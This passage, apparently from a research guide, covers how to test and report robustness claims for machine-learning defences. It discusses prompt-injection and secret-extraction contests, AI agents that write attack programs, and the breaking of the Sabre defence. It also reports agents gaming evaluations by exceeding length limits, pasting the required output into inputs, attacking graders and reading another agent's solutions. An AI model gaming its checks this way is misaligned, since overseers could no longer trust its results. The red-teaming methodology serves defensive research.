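Outsiders can also fail because their attack is weak. Suppose that a new defence has a probability *p* of being much weaker than its author claims, and that a particular attacker would discover this with probability *q*. If the attacker finds nothing, the probability that the claim is still badly overstated is

$$
\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}
$$

If *p* is 80% and the attacker finds half of all such weaknesses, a failed attack lowers the probability only to 67%. If the attacker finds nine in ten, it lowers the probability to 29%. A second failed attack, by someone who also finds half, would lower the 67% to 50%, but only if the two attackers miss weaknesses independently, and people who start from the same software tend to miss the same ones.

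Authors seldom know *q*, but they can estimate it roughly by giving attackers several defences, including one with a planted weakness, without saying which is which. Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks in much the same way by planting adversarial examples. An attacker's failure against the real defence is very weak evidence that the defence works if the attacker also missed the planted weakness. It is somewhat stronger evidence if the attacker found it, though a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

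### Terms to agree beforehand

The table lists suggested terms for four kinds of attacker. Before any attack begins, the author should write down the claim, the threat model and what counts as a break.

| Attacker | Access | Time | Reward | Scoring rule | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Running code, the trained model and the author's own attack | One or two weeks | Thanks in the paper, whatever the result | Lowest accuracy within the threat model, measured on a clean copy | A fresh reader found no simple mistake |
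| Paid team | The same, with the author on hand to answer questions | A fixed number of hours, such as 100 | A fixed fee and a bonus for a break | The same, with the hours spent before the first break | The defence withstood that many hours of skilled work |
| Public contest | Queries to the live system and a description of the defence | Several weeks, including unscored practice | Prizes that favour breaking the hardest defences | Success in each scenario, checked by a program where possible | Nobody who tried could break it with that access |
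| AI agent | Code, a library of earlier attacks and a computing budget | Hours or days | None | Success on cases the agent has never seen | Known attacks and variations on them did not work |

A colleague should get a set-up that already runs, because software faults could otherwise use up the fortnight. It is also better not to offer co-authorship in advance, because a co-author gains if the paper is accepted. The test has to come early enough for the author to withdraw the claim.

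Paid attackers have a different conflict of interest. A firm that hopes for more work from a client has some reason not to embarrass that client. A bonus for breaking the defence offsets this, as does a contract that requires the client to disclose the result whether or not the attack succeeds.

### A contest with separate defence and attack phases

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a contest they ran for SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Each defence had to stop a language model from revealing a secret of six letters and digits placed in its hidden instructions. Teams could add their own instructions, a short program to filter the model's answers, and a second filter that used a language model. The organisers gave each team $20 of credit for queries.

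Teams submitted their defences first and could not change them once the attack phase began. The organisers checked that each defended model could still answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of 72 submissions. Attackers could then practise as much as they liked on copies with random secrets. In the scored stage, which overlapped with practice, the secret was fixed, every conversation cost points, and a team had ten guesses. For each defence it broke, a team scored

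$$
\big(\max(0,\,1050-50c)+b\big)\times 0.85^{\,n}
$$

where *c* is the number of scored conversations the team used, *b* a bonus of up to 200 points for being among the first three to succeed, and *n* the number of teams that had extracted the secret. A team that broke a defence first, after three conversations, would get 935 points if nobody else managed it and about 217 if ten teams did. The rule sends attackers towards the defences that others can't break, where an extra attempt is most informative. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, by comparison, the organisers gave $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, which encourages people to shorten attacks that already work.

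All 44 defences failed at least once. Attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of the contest's 137,063 conversations, but on average about 27 teams tried each defence and about 14 succeeded. The teams had no description of the defences, so they were weaker attackers than Kerckhoffs's assumption calls for.

The most successful attackers worked out how each defence operated. The three winning defences all put false secrets into the model's instructions, and attackers learned to recognise these because they stayed the same from one conversation to the next. Some teams also used a filter to check their guesses without using up a scored one, because the system answered differently when the true secret appeared in its output. An author who thinks of a filter only as protection could easily overlook this use.

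The defenders wanted to win, so the result is more telling than that of an earlier contest, HackAPrompt, whose organisers wrote the defences themselves. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports more than 600,000 attack texts and $37,500 in prizes. But in the SaTML contest, protecting six characters was a narrow task, and the organisers had to change the rules several times. The charity Open Philanthropy paid for the SaTML prizes. Members of the winning teams co-wrote the paper, as did employees of Microsoft, which sells products built on language models.

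### A contest between models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested models rather than defences added to them. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models. In each scenario, the attacker could write text in one place that the agent would read, such as an email or a file of code. Attackers saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. To succeed, they had to make the agent take that action and hide the attack from its user in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

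Participants made 271,588 attempts, asked for a verdict on 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one participant broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so attackers were not running out of ideas when the contest closed. A longer contest would probably have produced more successes. The number of participants overstates how varied the attacks were, because a few skilled people contributed a large share of them. Five families of attacks worked across several models and scenarios with minimal changes, and just four of these people wrote every attack in four of the families.

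Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A stronger model can therefore look safe against attacks collected from weak models without having been seriously tested. This is a good reason to repeat such contests with new attacks, as the organisers have done. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, there were six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A three-week public bounty on complete agent products followed.

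The design limits what the 2026 results show. The organisers had the developers' extra safety filters switched off, so the rates apply to the models, not to the products people use. They judged each attack only once, and some successful attacks failed when repeated.

Others come from the organisers' interests. Gray Swan, which ran the contest and wrote the paper, also offers automated attack testing, which Anthropic used on Opus 4.5. Anthropic proposed the contest and commented on its design and on the draft, and its model came first. Google's model came last, and the paper has no co-author from Google. None of this shows that the ranking is wrong. Participants saw only random aliases for the models, so they couldn't favour a particular one, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Amazon also helped design the scenarios, yet one of its models was among the easiest to break with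 attacks reused from other models. But the organisers chose the scenarios and hold the attack texts, so most outsiders can't check the scores, though the British and American government institutes that received the full data could.

### Agents that write attack programs

An AI agent costs less than a contest and can start on the day the code is finished. *Claudini* (2026) tested how well agents can improve on existing attacks. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published GCG-type attack methods, along with their results and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote a program to search for attack texts rather than writing the texts itself. It then read the score, changed the program and tried again, about 100 times.

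One target was a safety classifier. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The strongest existing method got 19 of the 40 past the classifier, while the best programs from two separate runs got 30 and 32. In another experiment, agents developed methods by making three small models produce random strings of tokens. The best of these methods then succeeded every time against a much larger model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method, even after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

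The figures for the classifier are probably a little too high, because for each run the researchers reported the program with the highest success rate on the 40 test requests. When many similar programs are compared, the top score is partly luck. With 40 requests, luck could easily add several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30.

The agents invented little and mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted the settings. They did far worse when they started with only GCG. For Claude Opus 4.6, the remaining error on the random strings was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only GCG. Agents are therefore most useful against defences that known ideas can break, which include many of the defences in earlier sections.

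The method also extends to privacy. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) reports that agents found stronger membership inference attacks than the existing ones.

### Re-testing published defences automatically

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically re-tests ten published defences against prompt injection on five models. Its program starts with existing attack texts and ranks them by how many different user requests each one hijacks. A language model uses the ranking to predict what kind of defence is active, then writes one new text. The program tries that text, adds it to the ranking and repeats the process for a few rounds. It gets no information about the defence except which attacks succeeded, and it has to find a single text that works whatever the user asked for.

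Even this modest attacker found weaknesses in several defences. PIGuard, a classifier that Nasr and colleagues also tested, stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the new texts succeeded 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard with a more powerful search. The models and scoring differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a weaker attack can reveal a flaw without showing how serious it is.

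Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only Progent did the same against AutoDojo. Narisetty and colleagues, an unrelated team, had also failed to break Progent. Neither team's attack was strong, and AutoDojo had no information that it could target the model that writes Progent's permissions. Narisetty and colleagues also mention that on a separate benchmark, AgentDyn, Progent had trouble assigning permissions and blocked legitimate actions in realistic tasks.

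Stronger agents find more attacks that work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the Gray Swan contests succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They had teams of agents attack the same target in parallel. The agents could see one another's best attempts, leave notes on a shared board and get partial credit for near misses. An attack earned 0.4 points if it made the target call the right tool, and the other 0.6 was split equally among the details of the call, so an attack that got the tool and one of two details right scored 0.7. An attack counted as successful only if it scored above 0.99.

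The attacking agents broke even models that had resisted the contest attacks, and every target became easier to break as the attacking model improved. However, Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement while the target agent was booking a tutor. This let them test whether a model obeys text it should ignore, separately from whether it refuses harmful actions. A model could fail this test and still refuse to steal data, so the result doesn't contradict the low attack success rates in the contests. Google makes some of the tested models, and the team switched off the protections outside the models.

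### A routine check before publication

*Claudini* argues that attacks by such agents should be the "minimum bar" for evaluating a defence. Such testing no longer takes researchers much time. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), agents turned published jailbreak papers into working code in 28 minutes on average. Of 30 attacks, only two fell more than 10 percentage points short of the success rate in the original paper. Researchers could run every relevant known attack on their defence in a few days and then let an agent adapt the best ones.

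If the agent breaks the defence, the author can still change the paper. If it fails, that would be weak evidence that the defence is robust, because earlier agents failed to break many image defences in their original code. The result also depends on the agent, and an author who wants a good score can choose an old model or a small budget. A conference that required the check would therefore have to set both and raise them every year.

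Contaminated tests are one risk. While GPT-5.5 was working with only GCG in the *Claudini* study, it found another agent using the same computers, read that agent's solutions and started to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. An agent with internet access might also find the test cases, or a published attack on the defence it is testing. Finding such an attack is a problem when the aim is to estimate how often the agent would break a new defence, though not when the aim is just to break this one.

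Agents also exploit the scoring rule. When Claude ran out of real improvements in one run, it made its attack texts longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random starting points. Its score improved greatly on the training request but not on unseen requests. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could paste the required output into the input. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) shows the same problem outside security research, with agents passing programming tests by attacking the program that grades them. Testers can guard against this by keeping the final test cases and the grader on a machine the agent can't reach, and by reading a sample of the successful attacks. Scores may also drift when a commercial language model does the grading, because its owner can change the model. *AutoRISE* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite jailbreak programs, lists this among its limitations.

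Misuse is harder to deal with, because a tool for testing a defence can also be used to attack a product. Debenedetti and colleagues published every conversation from their contest, reasoning that attacks on a six-character secret could do little harm elsewhere. The *Claudini* researchers also released their attack programs, arguing that they need access to a model's internals and are not much stronger than earlier attacks. Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious, publishing their test software but only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an open model and on none of the closed ones. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on the open ones, and they offer to run the full test for others on request.

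Secrecy also makes testing harder. Kurakin and colleagues write that researchers can rerun almost none of the adaptive attackers when a new model appears, because their makers withhold the code or the attacking model. They found one they could reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. A university group may therefore have to test its defence with weaker tools than the large developers use. Developers could narrow the gap without publishing their attacks by running the stronger tools for outsiders on request, as Dziemian and colleagues do with their attack collection. But the group would then depend on a company that may have a competing product.

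## Reporting and reviewing a robustness claim

Anyone who attacks a defence after publication, whether a colleague, a contestant or an AI agent, has to work from the paper and whatever code its author released. Few people will try if the code is missing, and if the paper is vague about the attacker's limits, nobody can say whether a later attack has refuted the paper's robustness claim.

### A claim that somebody could refute

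Carlini and colleagues want every robustness claim to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. They write that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. A hypothetical abstract reads, "Our compression defence significantly improves robustness to adversarial attacks while maintaining accuracy." This sets no limit on the attacker, so the author can dismiss any successful attack as too strong, and a critic can claim success by changing the input in any way at all.

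A testable version names the network, the photographs, the attacker and a number:

> The released network, including its compression step, correctly classifies at least 440 of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, whatever changes of up to 8/255 per colour value an attacker makes. The attacker knows the code and the weights. On the unaltered photographs, the network gets 840 right, compared with 860 without the compression step.

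A critic can refute this claim by producing altered versions of the 1,000 photographs, all within the limit, of which the network gets fewer than 440 right. Others can check the result without understanding or trusting the critic's attack. The claim covers only these 1,000 photographs, so it has no sampling error. An author extending it to new photographs has to allow for a sampling error of about three percentage points in either direction.

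Suppose the author's own attacks left 461 photographs correctly classified. This is only an upper bound, so a critic could refute a claim of 461 by fooling the network on one more photograph. Claiming 440 allows for somewhat better attacks, because a critic would have to find 22 more failures to refute it. The threshold also has to be higher than the network's result without the compression step, or the paper makes no real claim about compression.

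The right threat model depends on what the defence is for. Carlini and colleagues contrast a paper on protecting one spam filter, whose attacker has no direct access to the model, with a paper measuring the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. The spam-filter paper needs a realistic attacker, while the self-driving paper needs a set of changes that covers what could go wrong. In both cases the author should justify the threat model's limits and say whether the claim covers only images.

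The 8-step limit doesn't apply to text, so a claim about a language model needs to limit the number of attempts instead. "Our filter blocks 99% of prompt injections" could become "An attacker who knows the filter, sees its score after each attempt and makes up to 800 attempts per case can trigger the injected action in at most 16 of these 80 cases." The author would also report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes with and without the filter. To refute the claim, a critic needs texts that work in 17 cases and a log showing that each was found within 800 attempts.

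### Attacks, budgets and costs

The author of the invented paper could report the attacks behind the 461 like this:

| Attack | Budget per photograph | Correct out of 1,000 | Author's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 840 | 860 without the compression step |
| PGD on the complete defence | 100 steps, 1 start | 835 | Failed because the compression step has no useful gradient |
| AutoAttack on the network alone, with the results passed to the complete defence | Standard settings | 640 | Compression removed many of the changes |
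| Square Attack on the complete defence | 5,000 queries | 590 | Weaker than the best gradient attack, as expected |
| PGD with a smooth stand-in for compression, cross-entropy loss | 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 495 | |
| The same with a margin loss, aimed at each wrong class | 1,000 steps, 5 starts for each of 9 classes | 472 | Strongest single attack |
| Worst result for each photograph | All of the above | 461 | |

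The failed attacks are worth listing because a critic can learn from the comments what the author has already tried and why it didn't work. If a comment is wrong, a critic may spot the mistake without running anything. The budgets are also worth reporting because they show how much computation the author has already tried. The strongest attack computed 45,000 gradients per photograph, so a critic is unlikely to get much further just by running it longer.

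Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report every attack setting and how they chose it, above all the number of steps. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each adapted to the defence, to a very long table of similar ones. PGD, for example, is almost the same as the basic iterative method except that it starts from a random point, so reporting both adds little. They also warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, because the network may have learned to resist that attack by masking its gradients.

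A long list of defeated attacks can be worthless if they all predate the defence. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), since replaced by the 2019 guide, illustrates this with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker reads the message by moving the letters back. Changing the 13 to 14 defeats that attack but makes the cipher no safer. Carlini added that well over half of the more than 200 defence papers he knew of already presented defences that stopped existing attacks, so one more would not be an advance.

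He also described what he considered the most common unfair comparison in the literature. A new defence keeps 90% accuracy against fixed attacks, an older one kept 10% against adaptive attacks, and the author claims an improvement of 80 points. Carlini and colleagues want new papers to report the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for the older defence. If its developers claimed 99% and later work reduced this to 80%, new papers should use 80%.

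Even a fair comparison is uncertain. Suppose the network in the example gets 410 photographs right without compression, under the strongest attack on it. The apparent gain from compression is then 51 photographs, but the true gain could be smaller or larger because both counts are upper bounds. It is more likely to be smaller, because the version with compression is harder to attack well.

A paper should report any loss of ordinary performance alongside the robustness figure. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are rare and mistakes under attack do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable. For defences that reject suspicious inputs, they suggest an ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of ordinary inputs rejected as the rejection threshold varies.

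Such a curve can still make a detector look better than it is, as Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* for data with one attack per 100 ordinary inputs. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs looks good on the curve, but at that ratio only 16% of its alarms are genuine. Authors should therefore also report what share of alarms would be genuine at the expected rate of attack.

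### Code and weights

Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the full source code and trained weights, which they regard as one of the most useful ways to eventually get errors in an evaluation corrected. An eight-page paper can rarely describe every detail of a defence, so the code is the definitive description. When Athalye's team re-tested the 2018 defences, it spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

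The released weights have to be the ones the author tested, because a critic who attacks a different network can't compare the results with the paper's. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a one-line command that runs the whole defence on a single input, because authors usually write code to process thousands of photographs efficiently and a critic first needs something simple and correct.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that authors list the exact version of each software library, release the data split or a script that recreates it, and record the computing environment and the random seeds. It also recommends keeping the code that reproduces a paper's figures separate from any general-purpose library. For a robustness claim, authors can usefully add the altered photographs and the result of each attack on each one. In the example,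 a critic could then start with the 461 photographs on which no attack has succeeded.

### A reviewer's procedure

A reviewer has a few hours, which is usually too little time to attack the defence thoroughly. Reading the paper in the following order helps the reviewer use that time well.

1. Read the threat model before the method. Check that it gives the attacker's goal, permitted changes and knowledge, and that the attacker knows how the defence works.
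2. Read how the defence works, and write down one or two attacks that might defeat it before looking at the results.
3. Look for those attacks, or better ones, in the evaluation. Check that they ran against the complete defence and that their loss rises only when the attack gets closer to success.
4. Look for warning signs in the figures, such as accuracy that rises with the limit.
5. Compare the result with that of the same network without the new component, and with the lowest known accuracy of earlier defences.
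6. Run the released code on a few inputs.

The second step comes before the results because a full table of defeated attacks can make a missing attack hard to notice. In the first step, a reviewer may find that a paper assumes an attacker unaware of the defence and cites Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors in support. Carlini and Wagner included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against a weak attacker. According to the 2019 guide, they regret not making this explicit and discourage the citation.

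Authors should put their strongest attack in the main text. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the August 2027 conference doesn't require reviewers to read optional appendices, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) has a similar rule. Reviewers who do read an appendix should check it against the code, because the appendix to the mixup inference paper described a stronger attack than the one the authors had run.

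Reviewers should not accept a paper that lacks results from an attack designed for the complete defence. Carlini wrote in 2018 that an evaluation without such an attack is fundamentally flawed even if it does everything else on his list. A missing threat model is nearly as serious, but authors can sometimes supply one if the experiments already fit it. Reviewers can ask for the worst result per photograph, the ordinary accuracy or a run with twice as many steps in the rebuttal (the authors' reply to the reviews), because authors can usually add these within days.

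A reviewer's request has to be specific. For papers submitted in August 2026, USENIX gives authors one week to respond, from 5 to 12 November. IEEE S&P's rules for 2027 are stricter about content. Authors may include new material only in an interactive rebuttal and only if reviewers asked for it, and any other new material leads to immediate rejection. A year earlier, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* let authors discuss new results that helped to clarify open questions. A reviewer who now writes only that "the evaluation is weak" may leave the author with no permitted way to answer.

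If the invented paper lacked the last two attacks, a reviewer could usefully ask the author to "run PGD on 200 photographs with a smooth stand-in for the compression step, a margin loss and 1,000 steps, and provide the altered photographs." The reviewer should also say in advance which result would change the recommendation. The author still has an interest in seeing this attack fail. The reviewer can reduce this problem by also asking for the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which the attack has to find planted adversarial examples.

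USENIX allows only the assigned committee members to see submitted code and treats it as confidentially as the paper. A reviewer who sent the code to an outside AI service so that an agent could attack the defence would probably break these rules. Running the agent on the conference's own computers would avoid this.

Reviewers can't accept a paper on a promise to test the defence against a better attack later. USENIX dropped major revisions for 2026 and now intends changes after provisional acceptance for matters such as clarifications and limitations. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, but it prints up to 500 words with each accepted paper explaining why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain. A reviewer can use this space to record, for instance, that the strongest attack ran for only 20 steps.

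### Why a checklist cannot replace thought

The 2019 guide includes a checklist in three groups: flaws that can invalidate a whole evaluation, pitfalls that are irrelevant to many defences, and tests that only a few defences need. The first item in the first group is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". Carlini and colleagues included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several failed evaluations they knew of. The list therefore covers mistakes people had made by February 2019, and Carlini and colleagues expected later mistakes to be different.

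They also thought that following the list blindly would probably do harm, partly because researchers can satisfy the wording of an item but miss its purpose. The list calls for at least one attack that uses no gradients, but in 2019 such attacks did badly against defences that make random choices. Researchers testing a random defence could run one of these attacks and mark the item as done, even though the attack would be expected to fail whether or not the defence worked. Similarly, researchers could supply a detector's ROC curve and still hide that five in six of its alarms would be false.

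Reviewers can also misuse the list by demanding every item, even those that don't apply. For example, a smooth stand-in is pointless if every part of the defence already has useful gradients. Such requests take time away from the one attack that might succeed. Carlini and colleagues suggest that authors justify any deliberate departure from the advice on severe flaws. Reviewers should accept a good reason.

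The original attack on the 2020 defence with one detector for each class mistakenly tried to fool every detector at once. No general checklist could cover this mistake, but a reviewer could have found it by asking what an attacker needs to achieve against this system and comparing the answer with the attack's loss function.

### How often published work falls short

In a study presented at USENIX Security in 2022, Arp and colleagues checked for ten methodological pitfalls in a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware. They examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every paper. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which summarises their counts, 90% of the papers had sampling bias, meaning data that didn't represent the real problem well, and 60% relied on an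 inappropriate threat model.

Several of the pitfalls apply directly to defences. One is choosing a detection threshold, or any other setting, on the same data that produces the final result. Adjusting a defence until one particular attack fails is similar. Arp and colleagues also tested the effect of the pitfalls in four areas of security and found that they could make results look better than they were. The 30 papers they reviewed are too few for precise percentages and were not about protecting models. But all 30 had at least three pitfalls, so it is unlikely that only careless authors are affected.

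Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking the reproducibility of nearly 750 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that 40% of the papers came with artefacts (code, data or similar material) and that 44% of those artefacts ran, which is about 18% of all the papers. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* puts the share that ran at 46% and reports that only 20% of the tested code gave the published results. If that 20% applies to all the papers with artefacts, about 8% of all the papers had code that reproduced their results.

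Newer work has similar gaps. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 on using language models to find and confirm software vulnerabilities. Of these, 59 had material that anyone could still download. Chen tried 18 of the 59. Ten ran as described, and one more ran after repairs to the software environment. With so few tests, the true share that runs as described could be from about a third to three quarters.

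An artefact may also contain no code, and a critic can't attack a defence with only a data file and instructions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes 1,892 artefacts from papers at the same four conferences between 2023 and 2025. The researchers set aside 504 of them, more than a quarter, because they contained no source code.

The most relevant figure for defences comes from AutoAdvExBench, described earlier. When building it, Carlini and colleagues got the code of only 46 out of 211 selected defence papers to run. They stress that they don't claim the other papers are wrong, but a critic with only a few hours could not have started an attack on nearly four in five of the defences. Code from recent papers may run more often, since the search covered ten years and many of the failures came from outdated libraries.

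Code that reproduces the published figure is not evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced ME-Net's published results, then lowered them with a better attack. Anyone who checked only reproducibility would have approved the original figures.

### What two security conferences require

USENIX Security and IEEE S&P have stricter rules on sharing code than on testing defences against attacks. USENIX introduced an open-science policy in 2025 and began requiring code and data at submission for the 2026 conference. It warned that it would reject papers without review if they lacked an appendix listing this material or explaining its absence, and that it would reject accepted papers whose authors withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason. The table compares the current rules for the 2027 conferences.

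| What authors have to do | USENIX Security 2027 | IEEE S&P 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Give reviewers the code and other artefacts | Required, or a written explanation | Strongly encouraged |
| Publish them after acceptance | Required wherever publication is possible | Strongly encouraged |
| Have a committee check that they work | Optional | Optional |

USENIX allows three extra days to upload the material, after which authors may not change it. IEEE S&P likewise forbids updates after the paper deadline. These rules stop authors from quietly repairing a defence while reviewers examine it.

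On its page about machine-learning submissions, USENIX advises researchers, but does not require them, to provide a threat model that sets out the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. USENIX also wants papers on robustness to describe an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. Neither the page nor the call for papers mentions adaptive attacks, so a researcher could follow all of USENIX's written rules and still test a defence only with a static attack. Reviewers who judge papers on rigour and correctness can object to this.

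The optional checks don't close this gap. At IEEE S&P, at least two members of a separate committee examine each artefact after the paper is accepted, and the authors can earn three badges. The first is for permanent public availability and the second is for complete, documented code that runs. For the third, the committee must reproduce the paper's main results within an agreed tolerance, sometimes in a smaller experiment.

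*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* objects that a badge for working code doesn't show that the code produced the paper's numbers, which may come from a more favourable run. The third badge largely answers this objection. For a defence, though, it means only that the author's attack fails again when somebody else runs it. To test the robustness claim, a committee would have to run a different attack.

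Neither these works nor the two conferences' published rules give evidence that a rule has made robustness claims more accurate. Requiring code probably helps more after publication than before it, because critics can start attacking sooner. Researchers could test the effect of USENIX's change for 2026 by re-attacking defences published at both conferences before and after it, and comparing how much each paper overstated its defence's accuracy. Few comparable defence papers appear each year, so a clear answer might take a long time.

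USENIX has tightened its rules on code but has also removed one way to publish the results of such checks. It invited replication papers, which confirm or refute earlier findings, for 2026, but no longer accepts them as a category for 2027.

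## Correcting the record and rewarding the work

A researcher who breaks a published defence has to convince its authors and then reach everyone who relies on their paper. Conferences offer few ways to reach those readers and give little credit for either task.

### What to do after a break

The attacker first has to confirm that the break is real, using the same checks Carlini made on the honeypot defence. The attacker reproduces the published accuracy before the attack and runs the altered inputs through a clean copy of the authors' code afterwards. Every altered input also has to stay within the limits of the paper's threat model.

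Critics sometimes make mistakes. Those who re-evaluated the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence first claimed that it was not robust, but later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) mention this case in *Position*, a paper arguing that conferences should publish more refutations.

The next step is to contact the authors, who may be able to point out that the critic misread the defence or tested an old version. Tramèr and colleagues did this for all thirteen defences before submitting their paper, and offered each team code or adversarial examples so it could check the result independently. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't answer. The critic shouldn't wait indefinitely for a reply, so it helps to name a publication date in the first message. Releasing the attack code, as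 Tramèr and colleagues did, lets everyone else check the attack too.

The critic also has to say exactly which claim fails. The previous section used an invented paper claiming that a network with a compression step gets at least 440 of 1,000 altered photographs right. A critic could write:

> We altered the 1,000 photographs within the paper's limit of 8/255, and the released network gets 300 of them right. The claim of at least 440 is therefore false. We have not tested other networks or other compression methods.

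Breaking one defence doesn't refute the idea behind it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some versions of the techniques they broke might still improve robustness, but that anyone claiming this would need to support the claim with a strong adaptive evaluation.

Some papers make claims too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's 2020 complaint about InstaHide, a method for protecting private training data. He objected that its authors called it private "without ever saying what that means", so no attack could count as a break. In such a case, a critic can propose a reasonable definition, show that the method fails under it, and invite the authors to offer a better one.

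### The Sabre case

In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a defence that filters the frequencies in an input and reconstructs it. They meant it to work even against attackers with complete knowledge of the model. IEEE S&P accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting.

On 6 May 2024, Carlini (2024) reported in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the published evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking, which he traced to a bug in the evaluation code. After he corrected one line in the original repository, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to zero. In a blog post the same day, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he said that some of the Sabre paper's claims were mathematically impossible and that its own figures showed the evaluation had gone wrong. If so, a reviewer could have found the problem without running any code, by looking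 for the warning signs described earlier.

Carlini had told Sabre's developers about the bug before he went public, and they responded by adding a component that the original paper had not described. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that this repair also had a bug, and that Carlini again had to change only one line. He revised his paper on 27 May and again on 1 July. This account comes from Carlini, who is a party to the dispute, but anyone with the repository can make the same changes and check the results.

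Carlini's first result refutes the claim in the published Sabre paper, whatever happens to later versions. The repaired Sabre is not the defence that reviewers accepted. Repairing a defence can still be worthwhile, because a bug in an evaluation doesn't prove that the underlying idea is bad, and engineers routinely fix a design after someone breaks it. But each new version needs its own number, a new claim and a new evaluation, preferably by someone other than its authors. Otherwise, authors can keep adding components while an unpaid critic has to start again each time.

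The conference kept Sabre in its programme, and Diallo presented it later that month. The conference doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the break. Carlini criticised it for having "again" accepted a defence that simple attacks could break. Withdrawing the paper over one unreviewed critique, published two weeks before the meeting, would have been hasty. But the organisers could have asked a committee member to test a one-line change and added a note to the paper if the result held up.

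### Where a correction can go

The usual responses to an error in a published paper are a retraction or an erratum, a short correction that later readers may never see. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) contrasts this with software, where developers routinely fix bugs in the next release. A published error can severely damage a career, so researchers have a reason to hide it. Authors might admit more readily that their defence had been broken if they could publish a dated new version that listed what had changed.

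A critic often can't start the correction process. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, requires authors to request a correction, and it leaves the original version in place. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no editorial board that could attach a correction to an accepted paper, and can't force authors to withdraw one. Conferences can publish corrections if they choose to. For example, USENIX (2024) lists two errata slips among the proceedings of that year's security conference.

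Retraction is practical even on a large scale. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports that IEEE has retracted papers on that scale since 2019, with the shortest turnaround times of the ten publishers studied, and suggests that ACM retracts too few. It also counts 98 retracted papers that publishers later reinstated, so decisions to retract can be wrong or premature.

Retraction would be excessive for most broken defences. If an honest evaluation fails only because somebody later invents a better attack, the paper is still a useful record of what the authors built and tried. A notice on the paper's page with the new accuracy and a link to the attack would be enough. The case for retraction is stronger when a bug produced the main result. In either case, authors can act without waiting for a publisher by putting the lower accuracy next to the original at the top of their code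 page and in any online copy of the paper.

### Why breaks of single defences go unpublished

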